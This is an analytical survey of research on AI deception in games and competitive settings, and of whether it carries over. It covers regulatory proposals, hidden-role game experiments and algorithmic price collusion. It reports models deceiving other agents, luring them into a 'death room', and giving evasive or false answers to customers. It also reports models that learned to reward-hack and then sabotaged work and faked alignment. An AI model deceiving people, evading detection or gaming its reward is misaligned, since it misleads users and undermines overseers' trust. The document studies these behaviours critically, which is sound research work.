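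Aguirre also sees danger in some systems that have fewer than all three properties. He says that systems with two have wider uses and higher risks, and will take major efforts to manage. Under his proposed rules, their developers would register them with a national authority before training. Before release, the developers would have to pass independent audits and provide a safety case, which is a reasoned argument with evidence that the risk of major harm is low enough. Systems with one property would face requirements that depended on their risk and use.

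A program that negotiated car sales on its own, better than expert salespeople, would be autonomous and intelligent but not general. Aguirre's criterion would therefore require a safety case for it, so the criterion holds up fairly well against the argument. But it doesn't distinguish that program from an equally autonomous and skilful one that manages a warehouse, where misleading people would gain nothing. The safety case would reveal the difference only if the auditors asked what the reward encouraged.

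Aguirre's liability rules are more lenient towards narrow systems. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability and would pay for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. For a narrow system, the ordinary rules would apply and a victim would usually have to prove fault, which could be hard for a car buyer who does not know that the program was hiding anything.

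Extending strict liability to narrow systems might help, but Russell doubts that it can control even the more capable systems. In *Human Compatible*, he imagines a household robot that delays a stranger's flight so its owner can keep a dinner date. He argues that making the owner or manufacturer pay for such acts would only ensure that the robot acted undetectably.

The car-selling program shows how far this applies to a narrow system. If each complaint cost $20,000 instead of $5,000, a 2% complaint rate would cost $400 per car, more than the $300 gained by hiding the fault. A program with no information about individual buyers would then learn to disclose faults. But if it could identify buyers who complain only 1% of the time, deceiving them would cost only $200 per car, so it would learn to deceive them and disclose faults to everyone else. Unlike Russell's robot, it could not delete its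 sales records, so an auditor could compare what it told different buyers.

Aguirre also calls personalised persuasion a significant threat from the systems he would permit. He suggests rules on privacy and manipulation, and assistants with a legal duty to put their users' interests first. He notes that calling something a tool does not make it safe, and gives a chainsaw as an example.

### Regulating the capacity to deceive

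Park and colleagues propose that regulators treat any AI system capable of deception, whether special-purpose or general, as high-risk or unacceptable-risk by default. Unacceptable-risk systems would be illegal. Developers of high-risk systems would have to assess and disclose the risks, test regularly for deceptive behaviour, log outputs automatically and report incidents. They would also have to allow for human oversight, provide backup systems that could correct deceptive behaviour, and protect their systems from theft. They could not release a system until reliable tests had shown that it was trustworthy.

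One objection to putting every AI system capable of deception in the top two risk categories is that the rule would cover harmless programs. In an afternoon, a student can write a program that solves Kuhn poker and learns to bluff with the jack. Against opponents who regularly misread its bets, the program would meet Park and colleagues' definition of deception, yet it seems to pose no risk that would require a risk management system. The rule would also cover nearly every capable language model, since nearly all of them can write a convincing falsehood if asked, so it would not help regulators tell these models apart.

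Park and colleagues anticipate part of the objection, acknowledging that AlphaStar and Cicero have no obvious use beyond their games. They argue, however, that the research behind these systems could later contribute to deceptive products and open-source models. This is the second version of the argument, and it has some force, but it supports oversight of research and publication, not special duties for anyone who runs a finished poker program. Logging every bluff Pluribus makes, for example, would not stop anyone from using its published algorithm.

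They also suggest that an ethics board might have steered Meta away from Diplomacy and towards a collaborative game. Meta would then have avoided building a program that gains from betraying its allies. The change would have done less about the methods, since an algorithm that learns to cooperate when rewarded for it can learn to betray in the same way. A purely collaborative game would also have been a poor test of negotiation, since most negotiation is between people whose interests conflict.

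A rule based on a system's tendency to deceive would be better targeted than one based on its skill at deception. Regulators could test whether a system misleads people in its intended setting, with its actual reward, when doing so would increase that reward. The student's poker program would raise no concern, but the car-selling program might fail. However, someone would have to run the test for each use, and its designers would have to think of the situations most likely to elicit deception.

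### Sorting systems by use

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, mostly according to what they are for. It bans a short list of practices, including the harmful deceptive techniques described earlier, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk uses, such as selecting job applicants, deciding who gets credit and running critical infrastructure. Systems at the two lower levels face transparency duties or no special duties, and general-purpose models have their own rules.

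The table shows how each approach would probably treat four invented systems.

| System | Aguirre | Park and colleagues | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student's Kuhn poker program | Few or no requirements | High risk by default | No special duties |
| An expert program that sells cars unaided | Safety case and audits | High risk if it can deceive | Not a listed high-risk use; illegal if it uses deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm |
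| A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Depends on risk and use | Not covered unless it can deceive | High risk |
| An office assistant that does most work unaided at expert level | Approval before training, and guarantees before release | High risk by default | Rules for general-purpose models, plus any for its particular use |

The Act handles the poker program sensibly, but its coverage of the car-selling program has a gap. Bargaining over the price of a car is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the developer would not have to test for deception in advance. The ban could still apply, but only if buyers suffered significant harm and someone noticed. A loss of $300 per car might not count as significant for any one buyer, even if the program sold 100,000 cars. Ordinary consumer law may be more useful, since it already covers sellers who hide faults.

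The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, where misleading an opponent is often the goal. Its research exemption matters most if the danger lies in reusable methods. Starace and colleagues designed their grading scheme to fill that gap. They modelled it on the safety levels of biology laboratories, which depend on what a microbe can do, regardless of the scientist's intent.

Their scheme scores a project on how severe the possible harm is, whether it can be undone, how many people it could affect, whether it would fall on vulnerable people, and how many basic ethical principles it could violate. The worst score determines which of four levels the project is assigned. At the third level, researchers would have to develop ways to detect and counter the deception as they develop it. At the fourth, they would also have to notify regulators, accept outside security audits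 and limit what they publish.

Such a scheme could be as indiscriminate as Park and colleagues' rule if reviewers counted every conceivable use of a method. With enough additions, the algorithm that solves Kuhn poker could help somebody commit fraud. When Starace and colleagues applied the scheme to eight cases, however, they found that a project's level consistently rose with its resemblance to real-world deception. By that standard, a program that bluffs with a jack would rank low, and a chatbot that practises winning strangers' trust would rank much higher, even if both were built for games.

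## Evidence from language models on whether deception carries over

To test whether deception learned in a game appears elsewhere, researchers need a system that can act both in the game and outside it. Pluribus only plays poker, so it cannot be tested this way. For now, researchers need a language model, since the same network can play a werewolf hiding among villagers and then answer a customer's question about a faulty suitcase.

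These tests provide limited evidence about narrow systems because they cover only one route of carry-over, the training of a general model. Language models have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes plenty of lies, and most have then been trained further to be honest assistants. A poker program has had neither kind of training. If a language model lies more after playing games, the games may have taught it something new or only made it more likely to use what it already knew. If it does not lie more, its earlier honesty training may have protected it, and a program without that training would lack that protection.

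### Lying when the rules call for it

Having an ordinary model play a game with no extra training mostly shows how competent it is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 having language models play Blood on the Clocktower, a party game similar to Werewolf. A good team plays against an evil team, and only the evil players know who their teammates are. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the lead evil player, the Demon, secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon in time.

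Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ranks the models from 386 games. In each one, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came out about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. Under the usual Elo formula, the stronger side's expected share of wins is

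1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) ≈ 0.92

so Astra should win about 92% of games between the two. That single figure covers both jobs, lying convincingly and catching liars, and it does not show how much of the improvement belongs to each.

The individual games show more about how the models deceive. In one, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. The village executed the teammate, and a good player's power then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

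In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the new Demon if the old one died. When the village cornered the Demon, Claude joined in the accusations and proposed that if the execution did not end the game, the village should next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint. Executing the Saint gives the evil team an immediate win. The Saint was sure the game would end, and agreed.

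Before making its move, the Opus player wrote in its private reasoning that the town "wouldn't have any way to know" about the succession. This reasoning describes what the other players could and could not find out, and the model's plan depends on their ignorance. A poker blueprint contains no such description. The reasoning is fairly good evidence of deception in the intentional sense, although a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions.

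Deception in Clocktower is poor evidence of a disposition to deceive outside the game, because an evil player who refused to mislead anyone would be playing badly. In Every's *We Made Top AI Models Compete in a Game of Diplomacy* (2025), the language models that did best also learned to lie and betray. Unlike Cicero, they had no separate planner to keep their promises loosely tied to their moves, but they too were playing a game whose rules allow betrayal.

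### Promises in simpler games

Clocktower is so complicated that it can be hard to tell which lies mattered. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses six standard one-round games in which each player publicly announces an action and then privately chooses one. The study covered nine leading models and checked every combination of announcements to find each case in which a player could break its word. The models broke their word in about 56.6% of scenarios.

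The study classifies each case of a player breaking its word in these games as strategic, selfish, altruistic or sabotaging, depending on whether it raises or lowers the player's own payoff and the group's. Models that broke their word at similar overall rates differed considerably in which kinds they chose.

Most models' written reasoning before acting showed no sign that they noticed they were breaking a promise. They worked out which action had the highest payoff and took it. A language model judged this from the text, so the finding depends on that judge's accuracy. If the finding is right, the models broke many of these promises without intending to deceive, which is close to what happened when Cicero replanned.

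*When Agents Lie* (2026) seems at first to contradict this. In its ten-round games, models that departed from their announcements had usually written the departure into their private plan beforehand. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick did so for more than 96% of their departures in two games, the Diners game, in which people who split a bill are tempted to order expensive food, and El Farol, in which everyone wants to visit a bar unless it is crowded.

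Both findings can be true, because a model can plan to order the lobster without registering that it has just promised to order the salad. To show that the model lied, researchers would need evidence that it had settled on the lobster before making the promise, and that it connected its plan to the promise.

*When Agents Lie* also reports that the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break its promises almost every time in another. How often a model breaks promises in one game is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in other games, let alone in settings such as an office.

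### Deceiving without being told to

A better test of disposition would give a model a reason to deceive without assigning it the role of a liar. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that. Four agents in a Minecraft world each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, and the fourth is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two agents who share one score 1 each, and agents in a larger group score nothing. Any agent in the death room loses a point. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others are unaware that any agent has this information.

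The informed agent can gain if another agent enters the death room. If all four agents knew about the death room and spread out as evenly as possible over the other three rooms, two would score 2 and two would score 1, an average of 1.5. If one agent enters the death room, the remaining three can each have a food room to themselves and score 2.

Although the informed agent had no instructions to deceive anyone, eight leading models acted deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Stronger models were no more honest than weaker ones in the same family.

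Casey and colleagues use a broad definition of deception that includes saying nothing. Grok 4.6 mostly said nothing, so its deception rate would fall a long way under a stricter definition. The rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 would fall much less, because these models proposed the death room to another agent in 90% and 82% of their runs.

The informed agents hardly needed to deceive the others. Votes were public and final, so an informed agent could claim a food room early and warn everyone else. Across all runs, the informed agent had a food room to itself 91% of the time, and this rate varied little with how honest it had been.

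Two changes to the prompt help show what the deception depends on. In one, the researchers told all four agents that someone knew the location of the death room, without saying who. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90% to 0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Opus 5. The transcripts suggest that the other agents pressed the informed agent to come forward. Most models then told the truth, but some lied outright. An agent made false statements about a room or about its own knowledge in one run of the original game and in 42 runs of this version, 28 of them with Grok 4.6. In nearly all 42, the agent denied having the information.

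In the other version, the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Opus 5's behavior changed much, and it still deceived the others in 76% of runs. The models may not have cared about the other agents, or they may have taken "fatal" to be one more rule in a game.

Casey and colleagues expect their results to matter in real deployments, where agents also have goals and private information and nobody tells them to deceive. But the prompt instructed each agent to maximise its score and told the informed agent that its knowledge was secret, which a model could reasonably read as permission to keep quiet. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take the consequences less seriously in a game. Testing the same models on a matching work task, such as dividing up shifts when only one agent knows that a site is unsafe, would show how much the game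 setting affects their behaviour.

### Training a model on hidden-role games

None of these experiments changed the models. To learn whether practising deception in a game alters behaviour elsewhere, researchers have to train a model on the game and then test it on something else. He, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*.

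The language model trained on three games in which one or two players have a hidden role. In Werewolves, two werewolves hide among four villagers. In Undercover, most players share a secret word and two have a slightly different one. In Insider, one player secretly knows a word that the others are trying to guess. Three more hidden-role games, Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, were kept back for testing.

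The model first learned to imitate the winning side's turns in 292 games played by stronger models. It then trained by reinforcement learning in games where it took one seat, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model played its teammates, and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, played the other team. The reward depended on who won, with a penalty for moves the game could not parse, and included no term for honesty.

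At each step the model played 36 starting positions eight times each, which came to about 52,000 games after 180 steps. Training compared the eight results from each position. Suppose the model won two of the eight. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every turn in the two wins then gets a weight of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.7, and every turn in the six losses gets about −0.6. This makes whatever the model said in the rare wins more likely, whether it was an honest deduction or a false accusation.

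To test whether deception carries over, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which the model is an assistant with some reason to hide bad news. In one, a customer asks about a product with a faulty zipper. Another language model, GPT-6-Luna, played the human and judged the replies. A reply counts as a partial lie if it conceals the problem or is evasive about it.

| Measure (%) | Untrained | After imitation | 180 steps of reinforcement | 240 steps |
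|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in the three training games | 33 | 57 | 81 | 86 |
| Wins in the three new games | 39 | 40 | 54 | 45 |
| Hidden player's speeches that accuse someone it knows is innocent | 17 | 22 | 34 | 40 |
| Hidden player's speeches that state a known falsehood | 20 | 13 | 8 | 7 |
| Assistant conversations: truthful | 16 | 26 | 21 | 24 |
| Assistant conversations: partial lie | 22 | 27 | 39 | 45 |
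| Assistant conversations: outright falsehood | 62 | 47 | 40 | 31 |

The last row fell at every stage, and by 240 steps it was half its original level. It should have risen if practice at deception made a model more deceptive in general. The untrained model would assure the customer that there were "no known issues", while the imitation-trained one was more likely to mention the zipper.

During reinforcement, the model replaced falsehoods with evasion, and the truthful share did not change significantly. It misled the human, by either falsehood or evasion, in about 74% of conversations after imitation and 76% after 240 steps of reinforcement.

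Hidden players in the games similarly told fewer checkable lies and made more false accusations, which are harder to disprove because nobody else can be sure who is innocent. The figures for known falsehoods leave out Undercover, where the hidden player often describes the other side's word as its own, so they make the decline look clearer than it was. But if a way of deceiving had carried over, one would expect a shift towards lies that are harder to disprove in both the games and the conversations, as happened here.

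This would matter outside a game. A customer who buys the suitcase after an evasive answer gets the same broken zipper as one who was told the zipper worked, but has weaker grounds for complaint. An auditor who searched the sales records for false statements would conclude that the model had improved.

### Other explanations for the change

The evidence that the games caused this shift is suggestive at best. He and colleagues did not train a comparison model in the same way on games without hidden roles, so some of the change may come from reinforcement learning in general. The model also changed in ways unrelated to strategy. After imitation, its replies were about half as long as before, which leaves less room for invented reassurance. After reinforcement learning, it did nothing on about 4% of its turns in the conversations, compared with 0.1% after imitation.

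The 31% figure also comes from a version that had trained for too long. Between 180 and 240 steps, the model improved at the training games but got worse at the new ones. In one game of Chameleon, its hidden player was caught and had to guess the secret word. It said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed "moo", its own clue. The 180-step version is the better one to judge, and its rate of outright falsehood fell less, from 47% to 40%.

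The games also rewarded players on the majority side for sharing what they knew. The Seer, a villager who can inspect one player each night, announced the results in 35% of speeches after imitation learning and 63% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning. The same network learned to share information in one role and to mislead in another, and either habit could have affected how it treated a customer.

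### Deception that worked on one opponent

Reinforcement learning improved the model's play as a hidden player against its training opponent, Gemma-3-27B, but not against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never met. Its win rate against Gemma rose from 52% after imitation training to 74% after 180 steps of reinforcement learning, while its win rate against Qwen was 37.5% at both points. The model's skills on the majority side carried over much better, with its win rate against Qwen rising from 41% to 57%.

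The Go program built to beat KataGo was an extreme case of this pattern. Some of the hidden players' tricks also seem to have exploited one opponent's blind spots. During training, they began copying their opponents almost word for word. The copied share of their speeches rose from 2% to 45% after 120 steps, then dropped to 3% by step 240.

This is mildly reassuring, because a model that has learned to fool Gemma in Werewolves has not thereby learned to fool people. But He and colleagues used only one training opponent, and they suggest that a varied group might teach deception that transfers. AlphaStar's league provided that kind of variety.

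### Honesty training that reached into a game

There is also some evidence of carry-over in the other direction. Casey and colleagues used the death-room game to test two existing methods for making a model more honest, both developed on questions about what the model knows or believes. One, called steering, changes the model's internal activity while it runs by adding a pattern associated with honest answers. The other trains the model further towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones, while an adversary disturbs its inputs.

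An unmodified Qwen3.6-27B deceived the other agents in 86% of runs. That rate fell to 6% after the honesty training and to 0% under the strongest steering. Neither method involved rooms, food or Minecraft.

This suggests that a language model's honesty inside a game is not wholly separate from its honesty outside it. If a change made outside games can affect honesty within them, training on games could presumably affect honesty elsewhere, though not necessarily as much. The test covered one model, and the two methods drew on the same data.

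The informed agent did worse when it was made more honest. It got a food room to itself in 80% of runs before the changes, but only 27% under the strongest steering and 37% after the honesty training. This was partly because the other agents acted on a warning faster than the informed agent claimed its room. A developer who cared only about the score would still have a reason to undo the changes.

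### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Competition may push a model towards deception even if its network isn't trained further. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models bid for a client's business in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines, and the client saw only what the bidders said. Afterwards the bidder reviewed the session and rewrote its own instructions before bidding again.

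Most of the deception was there at the beginning, although the paper's title and abstract describe it as emerging from this process. In the simplest version, with no rewriting and no mention of deception in the prompt, the six models told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of sessions, so that figure had little room to rise. The share of the bidder's turns containing a falsehood did rise, for example from 64% to 78% for GPT-5. The experiment allowed only one round of rewriting, so it is weak evidence that deception is stable over the long run.

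After GPT-5 rewrote its instructions, it lied more and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Agents told to rewrite their instructions honestly also won far more often than before, and one of them, Gemini-2.5-Pro, won every time. Better sales technique could therefore explain a good part of both improvements.

Ying and colleagues counted the distinct deceptive claims in each session. Two of the models on the honest path made 5.3 to 5.4 of them, compared with about 3.7 for models that had no guidance. The researchers interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort, but by their own definition it means that those agents made more false claims, in fewer turns. This makes the comparison between honest and deceptive strategies hard to trust.

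Ying and colleagues also tested whether a strategy developed in one scenario would work in nine others. Deceptive strategies did very well, with perfect win rates for two models, and an honest strategy for Qwen3-Max-Preview won 67% of the time. This shows that strategies can transfer from one bidding contest to another. The experiment did not test whether an agent that had learned to exaggerate in bids would also exaggerate to its own user.

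### Competing for customers, votes and attention

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trains models directly on persuading people, without a game. It therefore bears less on whether deception carries over than on the simpler argument that reward-driven methods produce deception wherever it increases reward. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people, each with a different personality, chose between two versions, and training then made the winning kind of message more likely. The models were instructed to stay truthful.

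In nine of ten comparisons, the trained models produced more of the harmful content that the researchers measured. The abstract reports large percentage increases, but the underlying rates are low. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under one training method, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. In the tenth comparison, disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

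The same Qwen sales model made more misrepresentations but sold barely any better, with a win rate of 50.08% against the untrained version. Perhaps the simulated customers rewarded a confident style that happens to produce more errors.

One objection to such experiments is that simulated customers are not people. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on real participants, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56%, a modest preference but clearly more than chance. A company could end up with misleading pitches by training on its customers' choices without checking the pitches closely, even if those customers don't enjoy being misled.

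### When a narrow lesson spreads

Experiments so far have found little sign that practising deception in a game makes a language model generally dishonest. Other research shows that narrow training can have surprisingly broad effects. In the best-known example, cited by El and Zou, Betley, Tan and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant added security flaws to its code without telling the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. It gave alarming answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of these questions. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for harmful or deceptive behaviour that spreads from narrow training to other areas.

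(*Moloch's Bargain* uses the same term in its subtitle, but it measured sales models on sales and election models on elections, so it did not test for spread in this sense.)

Specification gaming, often called reward hacking when it happens during training, can have the same effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) trained a model on real coding tasks from Anthropic after giving it information about ways to cheat on them. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to sabotage work, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to share its developers' aims.

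A poker player's bluff and a programmer's hidden security flaw both mislead someone for gain. If a model drew the same general lesson from both, training language models on the deception game Werewolf would be a bad idea. But everyone at the poker table has agreed to play a game that allows bluffing, and that difference may matter a great deal.

### What permission changes

Betley and colleagues isolated this difference in another version of their experiment. The assistant wrote the same code, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on these examples did not give alarming answers about other subjects. The code was identical, so what the model learned depended on what the code meant in context.

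Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) turned this into a method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They took training examples that contained an unwanted behaviour and changed the prompts to ask for it. For instance, if the example solution was code that passed only the supplied tests, they changed the prompt to request such code. On ordinary prompts after training, the model showed less of the behaviour than a model trained without the change, and it had still learned most of the useful skills. The method reduced unwanted behaviour in all four settings they tried. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar effect with reward hacking. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the sabotage and other misbehaviour largely disappeared.

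A plausible explanation is that training changes a model only as much as the reward requires. An obedient model will mostly cheat already when the prompt asks for it, so training needs to change little. If the prompt asks for honest work but the reward favours cheating, training has to make the model more likely to cheat unasked, and that tendency can show up in other settings.

A model lies more when its prompt allows deception. In the bidding experiment, explicit permission raised the share of GPT-5's turns containing a falsehood from 64% to 78%, even before any rewriting. This does not conflict with the finding that a model seems to lie less later if it learned to lie where lying was allowed than if it learned the same lies where lying was not allowed.

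### Whether a game's rules work as permission

No experiment described here tests whether a game's permission to bluff protects a model in the same way, but there are decent reasons to infer that it would. The rules of Werewolves instruct a werewolf to hide, much like a prompt that requests deception. Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt gave better protection if it strongly elicited the behaviour before training, and the Clocktower games suggest that a set of rules can elicit lying very strongly. The results of He and colleagues also fit. Their model practised misleading another language model whenever it had a hidden role, yet it told fewer outright falsehoods in the assistant conversations.

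That fit is weak support, because the other explanations for the fall have not been ruled out. The rise in evasive answers may also mean that the protection is incomplete. The rule "you are a werewolf" permits a model to lie about being a werewolf, but it does not obviously cover a general preference for claims that nobody can check. A model could pick up that preference without ever connecting it with werewolves.

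Much may also depend on how clearly deception is permitted. In the death-room game, the instructions told the informed agent to score well and that its knowledge was secret, but not whether it was allowed to lure the others to their deaths. Instructions for real tasks are often at least as vague. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) reported a debate about whether GPT-6 Astra had bypassed the rules or been resourceful when it ran a human-written bot in the StarSkirmish contest. Training that rewards a model for winning under instructions like these could teach it that exploiting unclear rules is acceptable.

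By the same reasoning, if permission to deceive is what keeps deception confined to the task where it was learned, a sales model that is told to be truthful but rewarded for sales should be more likely to deceive elsewhere than one that plays Werewolves, because its reward encourages what its instructions forbid. El and Zou did not look for deception outside the sales pitches.

An experiment could resolve much of this. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same hidden-role game with the same rewards. They would give the first copy the ordinary rules and tell it that all the players have agreed to bluffing. They would tell the second that it is in a real staff meeting, where colleagues are trying to find out who leaked a document and everyone is expected to tell the truth. They would then test both copies on the conversations about the faulty zipper. If the second copy lied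 to customers more than the first, then telling a model that the players have agreed to bluffing would be reducing how much deception carries over. If both lied more than a third copy trained on a cooperative game, then practice at deception would be carrying over whether or not anyone had agreed to it.

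## Narrow competitive systems in real use

Businesses already use narrow programs to set petrol prices, bid in electricity markets and bargain with suppliers. These programs work from prices, bids and past deals, and learned nothing from poker or Diplomacy. They are still a good test of the argument that a program can learn a harmful strategy because its own task rewards it, since that argument doesn't require anything to carry over from games. Researchers have studied this most closely in pricing, where the harmful strategy doesn't require deception because every price can be public.

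### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Two shops that sell similar products would both earn more if both charged high prices, but each can win customers by undercutting the other, which pulls prices down. Firms that agree to keep prices high usually break the law. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms keep prices high without an agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would do this on their own. Two simulated firms repeatedly set prices at the same moment, each choosing from 15 prices that ran from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level. Each program could see only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it stored an estimate of future profit, and after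 each round it updated one of these 3,375 numbers:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation)

In the main experiment, the speed of learning (α) was 0.15 and the weight on the future (δ) was 0.95. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to the price with the highest estimate. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

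The programs could not send messages and were not instructed to cooperate. Over 1,000 sessions, their profits ended up on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The average was 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

The model's demand formula shows what undercutting costs. Suppose each unit costs $1 to make and there are 1,000 potential customers. At the competitive price of about $1.47, each firm earns $223 a round, and at the monopoly price of about $1.93 it earns $337. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often $1.78. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The rival typically dropped its own price to about $1.54, whatever the size of the cut. The table assumes a cut to $1.62 and, for simplicity, that the program that made the cut then matches the rival's price.

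| Round | Cheater's price | Rival's price | Cheater's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $1.78 | $1.78 | $323 | $323 |
| The cut | $1.62 | $1.78 | $355 | $236 |
| The response | $1.54 | $1.54 | $250 | $250 |

The cheater gains $32 in one round and loses $73 in the next, and prices usually take several more rounds to recover. The forced price cut leaves the cheater worse off in more than 95% of cases.

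A program can learn this without modeling its rival's behavior. Suppose it estimates that undercutting is worth $6,400. It undercuts, earns $355, and reaches a situation where its best option has an estimated value of only $6,200, because rivals tend to charge less there. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.85 × 6,400 + 0.15 × (355 + 0.95 × 6,200), or about $6,377. Staying at $1.78 forever is worth 323 / (1 − 0.95) = $6,460, so the estimate for undercutting is now slightly further below the value of staying.

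Programs that had no memory of past prices, or that gave no weight to future profit, ended up close to competitive prices. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the other programs had learned to reward cooperation and punish undercutting.

### Whether the programs really punish

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices and the same price war after a forced price cut. They then switched learning off and examined what else would trigger the price war.

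When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, which could only help its rival, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In about nine pairs out of ten, play led back to the same prices from all 225 situations. Prices in those pairs would recover after any disturbance, so their recovery after a cut is poor evidence of a rule against cheating.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best long-run plan against each rival, with the rival's strategy held fixed. A single round of undercutting lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best plan would have raised profits by 17.5% on average. The gain was still 10.4% in five pairs trained until their strategies settled, as in the original study. Those programs kept prices high partly because they had stopped experimenting before they found a more profitable strategy.

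Calvano and colleagues counter that after a small price cut, both programs went below the cut price before climbing back, which would be odd if prices were just returning to their earlier level. But a table of 225 separate entries doesn't have to produce smooth price changes, so I would not put much weight on the dip.

A 2023 paper by Calvano and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of collusion between pricing programs. As *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains, they call collusion "genuine" if a scheme of rewards and punishments holds prices up, and "spurious" if the programs have merely failed to find a profitable way to undercut each other. Customers pay the same either way, but spurious collusion involves much less skill. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that high prices can arise among reasonable algorithms that make no threats.

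The most useful test of whether collusion carries over gave the programs new partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly). Programs that had trained together scored 0.669, while programs from different training runs scored 0.134 when paired. If each program had learned a general disposition to collude, the disposition should have survived a change of partner in an identical market. In Calvano and colleagues' version, the programs kept learning after the switch. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original training time.

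*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that supports the same conclusion. Agents that kept the same partner learned to charge more, even where no policy could retaliate.

A more practical objection is that the programs learn slowly. At one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at five minutes a round. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could do some of the training in simulation. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs using neural networks learned to collude faster than the simple kind, though only in some runs.

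Real competitors may also use different kinds of software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that when one of these simple learners faced a language model, the language model tried to establish high prices but the learner did not respond. None of these runs reached stable collusion within 1,000 rounds, whereas two language models reached it in about 195 rounds on average.

### Petrol stations and batteries

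The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred its use from pricing behaviour. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, explain that the researchers tracked how often each station changed its prices and how it responded to rivals, crude oil prices and the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these behaviours changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

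Stations that buy software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit. To account for this, the researchers used adoption across a station's whole brand to predict whether that station would adopt. They estimate that adoption raised margins by about 15%, which would add 1.2 cents a litre for a station that makes 8 cents.

The pattern across markets fits weaker competition better than it fits a general improvement in pricing. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and the increase was almost 40% compared with markets where none had. Stations in those markets also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to follow a rise.

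This is fairly good evidence that drivers paid more because of pricing software, but weaker evidence that the software taught itself to collude. A programmer can write a rule to match every price cut in a few minutes, and nobody outside the companies knows which stations used the same supplier. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or petrol brands.

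*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026), a study of large batteries in Australia's electricity market, suggests that a shared software supplier can by itself raise prices. Battery owners there use software to write their bids, and two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose software is known. Eschenbaum looked at batteries that held back power during the evening peak. He changed one battery's bid to offer the power at a lower price, then recalculated the market price and everyone's profits.

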